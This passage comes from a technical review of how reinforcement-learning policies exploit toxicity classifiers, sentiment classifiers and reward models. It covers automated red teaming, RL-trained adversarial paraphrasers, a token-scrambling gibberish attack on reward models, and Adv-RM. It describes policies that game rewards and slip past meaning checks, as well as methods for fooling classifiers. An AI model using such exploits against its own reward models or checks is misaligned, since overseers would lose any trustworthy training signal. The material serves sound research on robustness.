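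Crowdworkers confirmed that all four methods reduced toxicity, but they also found that quality fell, especially after openings in African-American English. After those openings, all the detoxified models tended to change the subject. Xu and colleagues traced this to the classifiers' training data. Annotators who don't know the dialect mistake it for abuse, and many genuinely toxic comments target minorities, so the dialect and identity words both occur often with the "toxic" label. In Pang and colleagues' terms, the misread dialect is label noise and the identity words are a natural spurious correlation.

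Human ratings from Welbl and colleagues support this explanation. When a model was trained on strictly filtered data, Perspective flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of openings in African-American English and 14% in White-aligned English. People rated the continuations' toxicity at 0.02 and 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the difference was within the margin of error.

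Neither group trained a policy, and Lu and colleagues did not measure which subjects or dialects their policy avoided. It is therefore a prediction, though a fairly safe one, that policies trained with reinforcement learning will avoid some of them, because the scores favor avoidance under any optimization method.

### Rewarding toxic replies

Red teaming means testing a chatbot by trying to provoke it. In automated red teaming, the policy writes a prompt, the chatbot under test (the *target*) replies, and the classifier scores the reply. As in Cohen and colleagues' experiment with the silent teacher, the policy does not write the scored text, so it can exploit a false alarm only by getting the target to write the text that causes one.

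*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a 280-billion-parameter chatbot based on DeepMind's Gopher as the target. The classifier was a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher fine-tuned on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. The reward was $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ was the classifier's probability that the chatbot's reply was offensive. Like log odds, this reward has no upper limit.

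Before reinforcement learning, the classifier labeled 3.7% of the chatbot's replies to the policy's questions as offensive. After training with the weakest KL penalty, it labeled over 40% as offensive, and 78% of the policy's questions contained the word "invisible". A typical question asked what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

Whether this is an exploit depends on how people would judge the replies. In Perez and colleagues' analysis, the classifier flagged 46.3% of replies containing "invisibility". In one printed example, the chatbot says it wants invisibility so that it can "get away with all sorts of stuff", and in another it says it wants to spy on people. Some readers would call these replies offensive and others just tasteless. Perez and colleagues measured success with the same classifier that supplied the reward. They warned that a flawed classifier could produce many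 false alarms, in which case people or other classifiers should confirm its findings.

In *No Offense Taken* (2023), a smaller experiment of the same kind, training again mostly amplified what the base model could already do. The experiment used GPT-2-large and a reward of the same unlimited form. In one case, the base model drew offensive replies 42.1% of the time and training raised the rate to 68.9%. In another, training raised the rate only from 3.7% to 4.2%.

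### Fooling the classifier or provoking the target

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) used an existing RoBERTa toxicity classifier in place of human judges to label sentences from the target model, GPT-2-xl. They then trained five new classifiers on these labels and used them as the reward for a policy. The RoBERTa classifier rated under 1% of the target's unprompted text as toxic, but 31% of its replies to the policy. The policy never trained on the RoBERTa classifier's scores, so this increase shows that it did more than fool the five new classifiers. However, the RoBERTa classifier may share their errors, because they were trained on its labels. The threshold for counting a text as toxic was also low, at a probability of 10%.

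The reward also included a bonus for varied prompts. Without the bonus, the policy wrote little except "would" and "you", and the judge rated none of the replies as toxic. If the five classifiers gave those replies high scores, the policy exploited the classifiers in the strict sense. Training may instead have broken down.

A second experiment, on truthfulness, is the clearest case of a fooled classifier. Casper and colleagues trained classifiers on CREAK, a set of about 11,500 claims labeled true or false, and rewarded a policy for getting GPT-3 to write text the classifiers labeled false. The share of replies labeled false rose from 61% to 95%, but the replies showed no apparent tendency to be untrue. Many were toxic or described violence, and made no factual claim. The classifiers had only two labels, so they had to label even this text true or false.

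The researchers then had people label 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements as true, false or neither, and trained new classifiers on those labels. The share of replies classified as false rose from 30% to 74%, and the replies now concerned Republicans, Democrats and Russia. Casper and colleagues considered this reward harder to exploit, although the new classifiers caught only 44% of false statements in testing, compared with 75% for the CREAK classifiers. The third label and the more relevant data seem to have mattered more than accuracy. Some of the new replies were still garbled. One that counted as false includes the words "typically purchase steroids have tonsil", which don't form a clear claim.

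### Polite replies with high toxicity scores

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) trained a 137-million-parameter GPT-2 with PPO. In most of the experiments, the reward was the probability of toxicity from a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier. The method adds a bonus for prompts unlike earlier ones, because plain reinforcement learning kept producing similar prompts. Of the nine prompts printed from plain reinforcement learning, seven ask, in cruder words, for the difference between a man and a Black person. Most of the replies are clearly racist, but the classifier also assigned a toxicity probability of more than 50% to a reply that only names the anatomical difference between men and women.

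When the target was an instruction-following chatbot, they added a penalty equal to a public detector's estimate of the probability that the prompt was gibberish. They wanted the prompts to read like human writing, and did not report that gibberish had fooled the toxicity classifier. The KL penalty could not have ensured natural prompts, because its coefficient was 0.001, so raising the toxicity score by 0.01 would offset 10 nats of drift. The gibberish penalty is far stronger, since a prompt that is certainly gibberish loses a full point, which is the most a toxic reply can earn. However, it applies only to prompts, so it does not prevent the classifier from wrongly flagging replies as toxic.

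Such false alarms appeared when the target was Llama 2, a chatbot with extensive safety training. The classifier in this case was a different RoBERTa model, trained on ToxiGen, a dataset of subtle hate speech. The policy found 196 prompts whose replies the classifier rated as toxic. One was "if I could be a doctor, what would it be?" Llama 2 thanked the user and explained that a language model cannot become a doctor, and the classifier gave this reply a 94% probability of being toxic. A polite refusal to discuss the life of a Chinese cook scored 88%, and a reply denying that college football is a real activity scored 51%. These replies are confused and a little condescending, but few people would call them toxic.

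Hong and colleagues presented these replies as successes. They also asked 16 people to provoke Llama 2 for five minutes each, and none of the 100 resulting prompts drew a reply that scored above 50%. They took this as evidence that automatic search finds failures people overlook. But the printed replies suggest that the policy got high scores by finding errors in the classifier, while the people were trying to get replies that were actually toxic.

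When a target is rarely toxic, most of the replies a classifier flags are likely to be harmless. Suppose a classifier catches every toxic reply and wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand. If 5% of a target's replies are toxic, only about 2% of the flags are false. If one reply in 100,000 is toxic, 99% of the flags are false. Perspective's high toxicity scores were likewise wrong more often after Welbl and colleagues filtered their models.

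### Checking with a second classifier

Rescoring outputs with a classifier that wasn't used in training is an easy way to check whether high toxicity scores are genuine. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) did this with an ELECTRA model for detecting hate speech. In a set-up close to that of Hong and colleagues, plain reinforcement learning had a success rate of 88.5% according to the training classifier, but a much lower one according to the held-out classifier. The drop was larger for policies trained to reach higher scores.

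Their own method stops rewarding extreme scores. It sets a target for the average score, such as 0.7, and adjusts the weight on toxicity during training, reducing it once the policy reaches the target. Training can then encourage variety. At similar success rates on the training classifier, this method did better on the held-out classifier than Hong and colleagues' method at all three levels tested. This agrees with the theory that training favors rare exploits because of their extreme scores.

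The low held-out score for plain training is harder to interpret. The policy had collapsed to a handful of prompts, so the score depends on how the second classifier happened to treat those few. That classifier also comes from DaNLP, a collection of tools for Danish. The prompts and replies were in English, so it may miss much of the toxicity.

Suppose a second classifier catches a share $s$ of the toxic replies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones. If it flags a share $h$ of all replies, the share that is really toxic is

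$$t = \frac{h-f}{s-f}$$

If the second classifier flags 40% of replies, catches 80% of the toxic ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, then 47% of the replies are toxic. If it catches only half of the toxic ones, then 78% are toxic. Without knowing these two rates, a researcher cannot tell whether a drop in the score means that the first classifier raised false alarms or that the second one missed real toxicity. People would have to label a few hundred of the policy's own replies to measure the rates, because both may differ on ordinary text.

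### Moderation models as rewards

Newer experiments replace the small hate-speech classifiers with Llama Guard, a series of larger language models that Meta trained for moderation. When Zhao and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 as the reward, their policy also found prompts about cyberattacks, which had not appeared with the hate-speech classifier. Llama Guard covers more kinds of harm, so it gives a policy more ways to earn reward.

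Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) reported in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* that policies hacked the RoBERTa hate-speech classifier when the target had safety training, which fits the polite replies from Llama 2. They checked the results with Llama Guard and then used it as the reward for safety-trained targets.

They also trained their policy differently, with a method called GFlowNet, so that it writes each prompt $x$ with a probability proportional to

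$$\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(\text{toxic})\big]\Big)\;\rho(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is the optimal-policy formula again, with the average log probability of toxicity as the reward. One of their examples, a clumsy prompt about extracting chemicals from a THC recipe, has a log toxicity score of −0.01 and a log probability of −87.5 under the base model. Another, a fluent prompt about disrupting a pharmacy, has a log toxicity score of −0.04 and a log probability of −26.0. With $\gamma = 1$, the optimal policy would make the clumsy prompt more likely than the fluent one only if $\beta$ were below about 0.0005. Lee and colleagues warned that a very small $\beta$ would probably push the policy toward unnatural prompts that the classifier overrates.

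*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) used Llama Guard 3 to score toxicity. It compared a new version of the method with several others, including Hong and colleagues' and Jailbreak-R1, a 2025 policy trained against eight models. The evaluation counts how many distinct kinds of attack succeed. It also tests how well attacks and defenses transfer by using one method's prompts for safety training. These measures are useful, but they would not reveal harmless text that Llama Guard 3 consistently misclassifies as toxic if the same classifier is also used to judge which attacks succeed.

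### Which known weaknesses reappear

| Known weakness | Training for low toxicity | Training for high toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Identity terms raise the score | Models lose text by and about minorities, though only methods other than reinforcement learning have shown this | Many prompts mention women, gay people or Black people, and many of the replies are hateful |
| Swear words raise the score | Not tested directly | Crude questions draw vulgar replies |
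| Misspellings hide insults | Not tested directly | No use to the policy, because they lower the score |
| Friendly words lower the score | Not tested directly | Llama 2's courteous replies scored as toxic anyway |

The swear-word row resembles Gröndahl and colleagues' finding that a single swear word can make a compliment score as toxic. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, a policy with a bonus for varied replies kept asking the same vulgar question about women. Most of the replies were crude, but one only defined the anatomical term, and the classifier rated it above 50% for toxicity too.

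The closest match to a known weakness involves identity terms, which toxicity classifiers can score as toxic even in harmless text. Bias researchers, rather than attackers, first documented this weakness. The match does not prove that the policies exploited it, because a prompt about a minority can raise the score either by drawing out real hatred or by getting the target to use a term the classifier scores as toxic. Researchers could help separate the two by replacing the identity term in each reply with a neutral one and scoring the reply again. If a harmless reply's score drops sharply, the term was responsible. A hateful reply also needs human judgment, because the replacement may remove the hatred too.

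## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

An ordinary toxicity policy earns no extra reward for disguising an insult rather than removing it, so the lack of disguised insults in its output doesn't show whether it could learn to write them. Several research groups have instead given a policy the attacker's task. The policy rewrites a text that the classifier labels correctly, and its reward rises as the classifier's confidence in that label falls. The easiest way to earn that reward would be to change the text's meaning, so researchers add penalties or checks to prevent this.

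These experiments show what reinforcement learning finds when a policy is trained specifically to fool the classifier. The checks are also informative, because researchers sometimes add one after seeing the policy do something unexpected.

### Training a paraphraser to attack

Roth and colleagues started with a paraphrasing version of T5, a language model that turns one text into another. They attacked two small sentiment classifiers. One was a DistilBERT model for single sentences from Rotten Tomatoes movie reviews. The other was a similar model for Financial PhraseBank, a collection of financial news that people labeled positive, neutral or negative from an investor's point of view. The reward for rewriting a text $y$ as $y'$ was

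$$r(y,y') = \max\Big(0,\ \min\big(10,\ 35\,\delta(y,y')\,[f_\ell(y) - f_\ell(y')]\big)\Big)$$

where $f_\ell$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and $\delta$ is 1 if the rewrite passes every check and 0 if it fails any. The reward reaches its maximum of 10 once the classifier's confidence has dropped by about 0.29. A rewrite that lowers it from 95% to 66% therefore earns as much as one that changes the label.

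Three of the checks used other models. A rewrite passed them if one model gave it less than a 20% chance of contradicting the original, another rated the two texts as close in meaning, and a third classified the rewrite as acceptable English. Training used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. It raises the probability of a rewrite in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a baseline, here the average reward for rewrites of the same text.

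Training also used a KL penalty of 0.4 points per nat, averaged over the tokens in the rewrite. This is weak compared with a maximum reward of 10. Even if the base model gave every token in a rewrite a probability of one in 100,000, the penalty would be at most 4.6 points. The checks therefore probably did more than the KL penalty to keep the text readable.

At test time, the policy produced 48 rewrites of each text. An attack succeeded if at least one of them changed the label and passed every check. Roth and colleagues applied the same checks to several token-modification attacks:

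| Attack | Success, movie reviews | Queries per text | Success, financial news | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser before training | 14.5% | 48 | 11.3% | 48 |
| Paraphraser after training | 85.5% | 48 | 88.1% | 48 |
| TextFooler | 67.7% | 52 | 50.9% | 72 |
| Strongest token-modification attack | 93.9% | 976 | 91.2% | 1,331 |

The trained policy came close to the strongest attack with far fewer queries per text, but these counts exclude queries made during training. It trained on 2,972 movie-review sentences for up to 100 rounds, rewriting each sentence at least once per round. The results are from the best of three runs, and success varied widely between runs.

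Some of the successful attacks changed the sentiment of the text, so they were not errors by the classifier. Three of the researchers compared rewrites of 41 financial news items with the originals, without knowing which method had produced each rewrite. They judged that the trained policy kept the original sentiment in 59% of cases, the strongest token-modification attack in 50%, and the untrained paraphraser in all of them. Training had therefore taught the policy to get past the checks on meaning as well as to fool the classifier.

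### Two tricks that needed new rules

Roth and colleagues added two more checks by trial and error during early training. One requires the rewrite to be within 30 characters of the original's length, because the policy could otherwise write very short sentences. In their example, a review complains that the film *Safe Conduct* "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye", and the rewrite is just "safe conduct."

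A bare title expresses no sentiment, so neither label is clearly wrong. The checks failed, because they should have rejected a rewrite that drops the verdict. Pang and colleagues' summarization policy also learned to write almost nothing, but there the reward classifier was at fault. Swapping a few words would not produce either text, but attackers that can rewrite a whole text can also learn to produce very short outputs.

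The other added check bans contrast phrases such as "however" or "nonetheless" at the start or end of a rewrite, unless the original already has one there. The policy had learned to attach them to texts of either sentiment to soften the classifier's verdict. A negative review that ends in "nonetheless" is still negative, so this trick does exploit the classifier. It probably works because contrast words often accompany mixed opinions in real reviews, which would make them a naturally occurring spurious correlation.

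The trained policy seems to have got around the ban on contrast words at the very end of a sentence by putting them earlier. Roth and colleagues printed rewrites of a negative review about "unlikable characters". With one method of generating text, all eight of the policy's rewrites end in "but there is something" or a cut-off version of it. With another, all eight have a "but" in the middle, as in "but often displays its own quirky hip". None of the untrained paraphraser's rewrites from the same two methods contains "but".

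The financial policy learned to insert good news. One original text reports that a company will cut up to ten jobs, and in the rewrites the company will "see success in" or "benefit from" the cuts. This resembles the added-word attacks on hate-speech classifiers. It also changes the text's claims, which may be one reason so many of the financial rewrites lost their original sentiment.

Roth and colleagues wanted a paraphrase tailored to each text, but they noticed that the same phrases recurred in rewrites of different texts, and they compared these phrases to universal triggers. Like any policy, theirs had to learn patterns that work on many texts, which is probably also why sentiment policies repeat stock phrases.

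### How the tricks compare with published attacks

Roth and colleagues also published a list of other text the policy wrote during training. The table shows these examples alongside the families of published attacks.

| What the policy did | Closest published family |
|---|---|
| Replaced "hit" with "strike" | Synonym swaps |
| Added odd capitals, stray punctuation or a symbol inside a word | Misspelled and broken words |
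| Attached "however" or "nonetheless" | Added words or universal triggers |
| Added a phone number, a repeated phrase or a string of "and"s | Added words |
| Replaced an English word with a French one | Synonym swaps, loosely |
| Turned the ending into a rhetorical question | Changes of style |
| Wrote only the film's title | None |
| Dropped "fails to", which reversed the verdict | None, because the correct label changes |

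All five attack families appear, but Roth and colleagues did not report how often the policy used each trick or how much reward it brought, and a policy tries many things that don't increase its reward. The evidence is strongest for the tricks they had to ban and the phrases that the policy used habitually. The broken words are still notable, because nobody has found disguised spellings in the published output of ordinary sentiment policies. This policy had to keep the original meaning and had a weak KL penalty, and theory predicts disguised spellings under those conditions.

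In *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) trained a paraphraser to attack DistilBERT sentiment classifiers in several languages, using gradients from the classifier instead of reinforcement learning. When they removed the check on language, the paraphrase of a German review contained the Spanish word for "help". When they removed the check on meaning, praise for raw cashews became a plan to eat "raw cashiers". Longer training made the attack stronger but the text worse. Foreign words appeared with both this method and reinforcement learning, which suggests that they don't depend on the details of either algorithm.

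The clearest match with a published attack comes from a policy trained against an older and simpler classifier. In *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, Wong (2017) trained a policy to rewrite spam so that a filter would accept it. The filter, which Wong had trained on emails from the energy company Enron, was a Naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as separate evidence and adds the evidence up. The reward combined the filter's confidence that the rewritten message was legitimate with a measure of its similarity to the original.

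At first, the policy replaced or deleted words typical of spam. Later it discarded the original message and wrote strings of office jargon such as "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda ebiz", which Wong called "Enronese". The high score from the filter outweighed the penalty for losing the meaning, which Wong described as reward hacking.

Gröndahl and colleagues published nearly the same trick the following year, adding words from the harmless part of a hate-speech classifier's training data to hateful comments. Wong's policy came first, so this is not strictly a rediscovery, but the two searches found the same kind of trick independently. A Naive Bayes filter ignores word order and context by design, so the weakness Wong's policy exploited is unusually clear. Wong's other evidence is weak, because the rewrites that kept the meaning of ordinary spam raised the filter's confidence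 without changing its decision, and every run collapsed into repetitive text within four passes through the data.

### Policies that start with known tricks

A policy can't rediscover tricks that researchers supply, but its choices among them can still be informative. In *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019) first trained a policy on paraphrases and artificial misspellings. They then rewarded it for fooling a word-based classifier of IMDB reviews, with smaller rewards for staying close to the original meaning and spelling. The classifier's accuracy was 89.95% on the original reviews, about 56% on the policy's rewrites before reinforcement learning, and 18.5% on its rewrites afterward.

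Three people labeled the sentiment of each of 100 successful rewrites, and 94.6% of their labels matched the original text's label. Most of these successes were therefore real errors by the classifier. The rate of matching labels is much higher than the 59% that Roth and colleagues found, although the texts and raters were different. Reinforcement learning greatly improved the policy's choice of what to change, though it was not the source of the misspellings.

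*ReinforceBug* (Sabir, Babar and Gaire, 2021) restricted its policy to 14 kinds of edit, including typos, lookalike characters, synonyms and added words that often occur in similar contexts. Each action changes one word in every text that contains it and has not yet been successfully attacked. The policy succeeded on 31.2% of comments against a toxicity classifier, compared with 21.0% for TextFooler, and on 39.4% of Yelp reviews against a sentiment classifier, compared with 33.8% for TextFooler.

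The policy came to prefer substituting synonyms and adding related words. It used typos moderately often and lookalike characters rarely. The reward partly explains this preference, since it favored similar meaning and penalized spelling and grammar errors. Sabir and colleagues also point out that the policy had few lookalikes to choose from for each word. The preference is therefore weak evidence about which edits fool classifiers best, but it shows how penalizing unusual text can steer a policy toward fluent edits.

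These attacks transferred fairly well. Between 65% and 72% of the successful toxicity examples also fooled three other classifiers trained on the same data, compared with 53% to 66% of TextFooler's. For Yelp, 34% to 37% transferred, compared with 23% to 27% of TextFooler's. Changing the same word across many texts may exploit weaknesses in the shared training data more than the quirks of one classifier. If so, a policy's exploits would also be more likely to match an attacker's.

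*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to replace up to three tokens in order to fool BERT classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. On one standard dataset, the attack reduced accuracy to 2.03% with an average of 13 queries, compared with 4.00% and 60 queries for TextFooler. An untrained version of the attacker reduced accuracy to 5.73%, so most of the drop came from the search procedure rather than reinforcement learning.

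In one example, the attacker replaced the final period of a sentence with the letter "g", which turned "people" into "peopleg" and changed the classifier's answer. Chen and colleagues had not trained the attacker on misspellings. The reward in this experiment depended only on the classifier's confidence, so a misspelling carried no penalty beyond using up one of the three replacements.

### Searching outside natural language

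All of these attackers edit or rewrite ordinary text, so most of what they try is still close to ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues removed this limit in their gibberish attack on reward models. Their most effective version works as follows:

1. Before training, a program draws up a random table that replaces each token in the vocabulary with another, apart from a few special tokens. The table never changes.
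2. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads a user's request and writes eight replies.
3. The program replaces every token in each reply according to the table, which turns fluent language into nonsense.
4. The reward model scores the nonsense as an answer to the original request.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, compares the eight scores and raises the probability of the tokens the policy wrote in the better-scoring replies. There is no KL penalty.

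The target was a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Scrambling alone was not an effective attack. Before training, the scrambled replies had an average score of −18.15, well below the average for random tokens, and about 1% of them scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same request.

Training raised this average to +43.78, about 26 points above GPT-5's. The test used 100 requests from a separate collection, with eight replies to each, and all 800 replies scored higher than GPT-5's answers. One request asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The reply repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. It scored +43.75, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63.

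Zhang and colleagues also tried a version without a random table. They looked up the token numbers produced by the policy, Qwen3-8B, in Llama's vocabulary, where the same numbers stand for different text. The resulting replies averaged +33.64, and 97.6% scored higher than GPT-5's answers. Against a second reward model, built on Qwen, the two versions averaged +14.81 and +16.86, and GPT-5 averaged +8.12. The weakness therefore appears in both reward models, but they belong to the same series and may share much of their training data.

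A policy that writes meaningless tokens in answer to any request has learned something like a universal trigger. The main difference is that its output is much longer. Zhang and colleagues found that the Qwen policy's full 2,048-token replies averaged more than +30 against the Llama-based reward model, but only about +7 when cut to the first 1,792 tokens. A search for triggers of three or ten words would probably have missed this exploit. Adv-RM, an earlier attack that also used reinforcement learning, would have missed it too because it searched only readable text.

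### Why an ordinary policy might not find the gibberish

The random table changes which texts the policy is likely to try. Write $\Phi$ for the replacement of tokens and $z$ for the text that the reward model sees. Before training, the probability that the reward model sees $z$ is

$$\rho_\Phi(z) = \rho\big(\Phi^{-1}(z)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(z)$ is the text the policy has to write for $z$ to come out. Without the table, the probability is simply $\rho(z)$. The table matches tokens one to one, so it doesn't make any new text possible. An ordinary Llama policy could in principle write the same gibberish, but it would hardly ever sample it.

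With perfect training and no KL penalty, the table would make no difference, but the result of real training depends on the model it starts from. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes how training tends to stay near the base model even without a penalty, because it reweights outputs that are already likely. An ordinary policy begins with readable answers and can earn more reward by improving them, but the policy behind the random table had none to improve, because everything it wrote reached the reward model as nonsense.

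A KL penalty would add a second obstacle, whose size depends on $\beta$. At a $\beta$ of 0.2, the gibberish's 26-point advantage over GPT-5's answers would offset about 131 nats of divergence. Llama's vocabulary has roughly 128,000 tokens, so a token to which the base model assigns only uniform probability adds about 11.8 nats. The advantage would offset only eleven such tokens, and the rest of a long reply would have to be repetition that adds little divergence. At a $\beta$ of 0.001, it would offset more than 2,200 of them, which is more than the whole reply contains. With a penalty that weak, the main protection is that the policy is unlikely to sample the gibberish in the first place.

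The experiment does not show how strong that protection is or how much the table contributed, because Zhang and colleagues did not report a run with the same policy and reward model but no table. Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment policy learned to produce gibberish without a table once they removed the KL penalty, although it was trained against a much smaller classifier. Ordinary policies do not write through a scrambling table, so the attack's success rate does not estimate how often normal training would go wrong. Sentiment or toxicity classifiers might also respond to such text differently from the reward models tested.

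Anyone with the gibberish and the original Llama model could easily fill part of the gap by calculating how probable each reply is without the table. The optimal-policy formula would then give the value of $\beta$ below which an ordinary policy should prefer the gibberish to a good answer. Training the same policy without the table, both with and without a KL penalty, would show whether it ever learns to produce the gibberish.

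## Studies that apply attacks and policy training to the same model

The gibberish attack doesn't show whether an ordinary policy would find what a deliberate attacker finds. The most direct test is to run an attack and train a policy against the same model, then compare the outputs. Nobody seems to have published such a test on a sentiment or toxicity classifier, but several groups have run all or part of it on larger models that supply rewards. They tested ordinary reward models, process reward models (which score each step of a solution), and judges (language models that grade an answer, often by comparing it with a known correct one).

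### A policy trained to find a reward model's errors

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) made the most complete comparison in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. Their attacker, Adv-RM, is a policy that learns by reinforcement learning to write bad responses that a target reward model scores highly. People can't rate every response during training, so the method needs an automatic sign that a response is bad. Adv-RM uses a second reward model for this and looks for responses on which the two models disagree sharply. If $r_1$ is the target's score and $r_2$ the second model's, the attacker's reward for answering request $x$ with $y$ is

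$$r_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the base model's responses to the same request, and $C$ is a constant that makes missing this threshold always worse than reaching it. Both models' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and $\lambda$ is between 8 and 12. Once the target scores a response above $T(x)$, the attacker therefore gains much more by lowering the second model's score than by raising the target's further.

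The method relies on disagreement being a sign of poor quality, which was true only when the disagreement was large. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 among the base model's ordinary responses and −0.70 among the attacker's responses.

In a synthetic test, Bukharin and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on its preferences, a target and a second model, varying only the random seed that set the order of the training data. An attack succeeded if the target scored one response above another and the gold model scored them in the reverse order. A stricter version required the target to score the response above average while the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average.

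They also attacked the target with TextFooler's synonym swaps and with a style attack that rewrote responses in styles such as Shakespearean English or biblical prose. Finally, they overtrained an ordinary policy on the target's score, using three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The table shows success rates on held-out requests.

| Method | Success | Success, strict version |
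|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 18.8% | 0% |
| Style rewriting | 0% | 0% |
| Overtrained ordinary policy | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |

The strict version puts TextFooler at a disadvantage because synonym swaps mostly preserve meaning, so they rarely make a response bad enough to fall that far below average. TextFooler's result of zero therefore shows only that it seldom produces terrible text that the target scores highly. Synonym swaps may still change the target's scores.

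Comparing the two policies is more informative because both learned from the same target's scores. The overtrained policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The target had errors that a dedicated attacker could exploit on every request, but an ordinary policy hardly exploited them even after three times the useful amount of training.

The same was true of three leading reward models. Four people compared pairs of responses, using 50 samples per method, without knowing which method had produced each response. This test used the looser definition of success.

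| Target | TextFooler | Overtrained ordinary policy | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 19.6% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13.2% | 23.6% | 83.0% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 17.9% | 17.7% | 78.9% |

The standard errors for TextFooler and the overtrained policy are five or six percentage points, so these results don't clearly separate the two. Both are far behind Adv-RM.

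Two language models also judged the pairs, and their results varied widely. TextFooler's attacks on the Skywork model had a success rate of 56% according to DeepSeek-R1 and 2% according to Llama 405B. Adv-RM's attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model had a success rate of 83% according to human raters but only 24% according to Llama 405B, a figure that on its own would make the reward model seem fairly robust. Bukharin and colleagues warned that the attacks may also fool a model used as a judge.

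### Why each model had a different flaw

Adv-RM found a different attack for each of the three target models. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the request. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter one overrated text without punctuation. Attacks transferred weakly between the Skywork model and the Nemotron models, and not at all between the two Nemotron models.

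The attack's objective partly explains this. Adv-RM rewards the attacker for writing text that a second model scores low. When it attacked the 340-billion-parameter model, the second model was the 70-billion-parameter one, so the text was unlikely to fool that model too. When it attacked the 70-billion-parameter model, the second model was an in-house one, so the lack of transfer to the larger model is better evidence that the two models have different flaws.

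In the terms used earlier for adversarial examples, Adv-RM looks for bugs specific to one model and avoids weaknesses that several models share. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss responses that every model overrates. They also found that the attack depends heavily on the second model. When they gave the two models equal weight, strict success on the training requests fell from 92.9% to 16.4%.

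An ordinary policy is not penalized for exploiting weaknesses that reward models share. If many reward models overrate heavy formatting, the attacker's objective ruled out the exploit that the ordinary policy found first. The difference between their exploits is therefore weak evidence that policies and attackers generally find different ones. A fairer comparison would reward the attacker only for fooling the target, with people or a known answer supplying the gold score.

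### Repairing the reward model with its own attacks

The second half of the study uses a repair test to see whether the attacker's exploits and the ordinary policy's have a common cause. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect responses that Adv-RM wrote during training. Keep those that the target scored above the threshold and on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly.
2. Pair each with a response from the base model that the target scored above average, and label the base model's response as the better one.
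3. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original human preferences and train a new reward model from scratch.
4. Attack the new model and repeat. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

Bukharin and colleagues then trained ordinary policies against two 8-billion-parameter reward models, the repaired one and a conventional one. Policies trained against the repaired model stayed better than the base model for two to three times as many steps as those trained against the conventional one. In the synthetic setting, the repair slowed reward hacking but raised the best gold score only slightly.

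The repair barely changed the reward model's performance on ordinary text, moving its RewardBench score from 83.3 to 84.0. A general improvement in accuracy is therefore unlikely to explain why training stayed useful for longer. Some link between the attacks and the ordinary policy's exploits is more plausible, even though the two kinds of exploit looked very different.

The inference is weaker because a competing method, RRM, also did well without using attacks, though it was less stable than Adv-RM. RRM adds training comparisons in which the worse response was written for a different request. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training the reward model on any unusual bad text, whether or not the text exploits a flaw.

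The final policies got worse with more than about 1,000 attack examples. Bukharin and colleagues attribute this to the attacks being too similar to one another. The full procedure used 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as conventional training.

### Process reward models

*Reward Under Attack*, by Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), compares simple edits, a white-box attack and policy training as tests of process reward models for mathematics. Skywork's model estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and its last estimate is the reward. Qwen's model scores each step to identify the first mistake, so the reward is the lowest score of any step.

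The edit tests used 7-billion-parameter versions of both models. Rewording a solution, making it longer or shorter, or reordering phrases within a step changed the average score by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Inserting a false assumption lowered Qwen's score by 0.78 on average but Skywork's by 0.15. Deleting the question and keeping the solution lowered Qwen's score by only 0.07.

For the white-box attack, they used gradients to find strings of up to 100 tokens that raised the average score of eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition. They then added the same strings to eight solutions from the 2025 competition. This is a universal trigger attack like that of Wallace and colleagues, but with a much longer trigger.

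Finally, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the 2024 problems, with a process reward model as the only source of reward.

| Reward model | Held-out score without attack | With 100 attack tokens | Reward after policy training | Accuracy in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 0.305 | 0.924 | Above 0.8 | 3–4% at its peak |
| Skywork, 7B | 0.320 | 0.377 | Not tested | Not tested |
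| Qwen, 7B | 0.287 | 0.245 | 1.0 | 0% |

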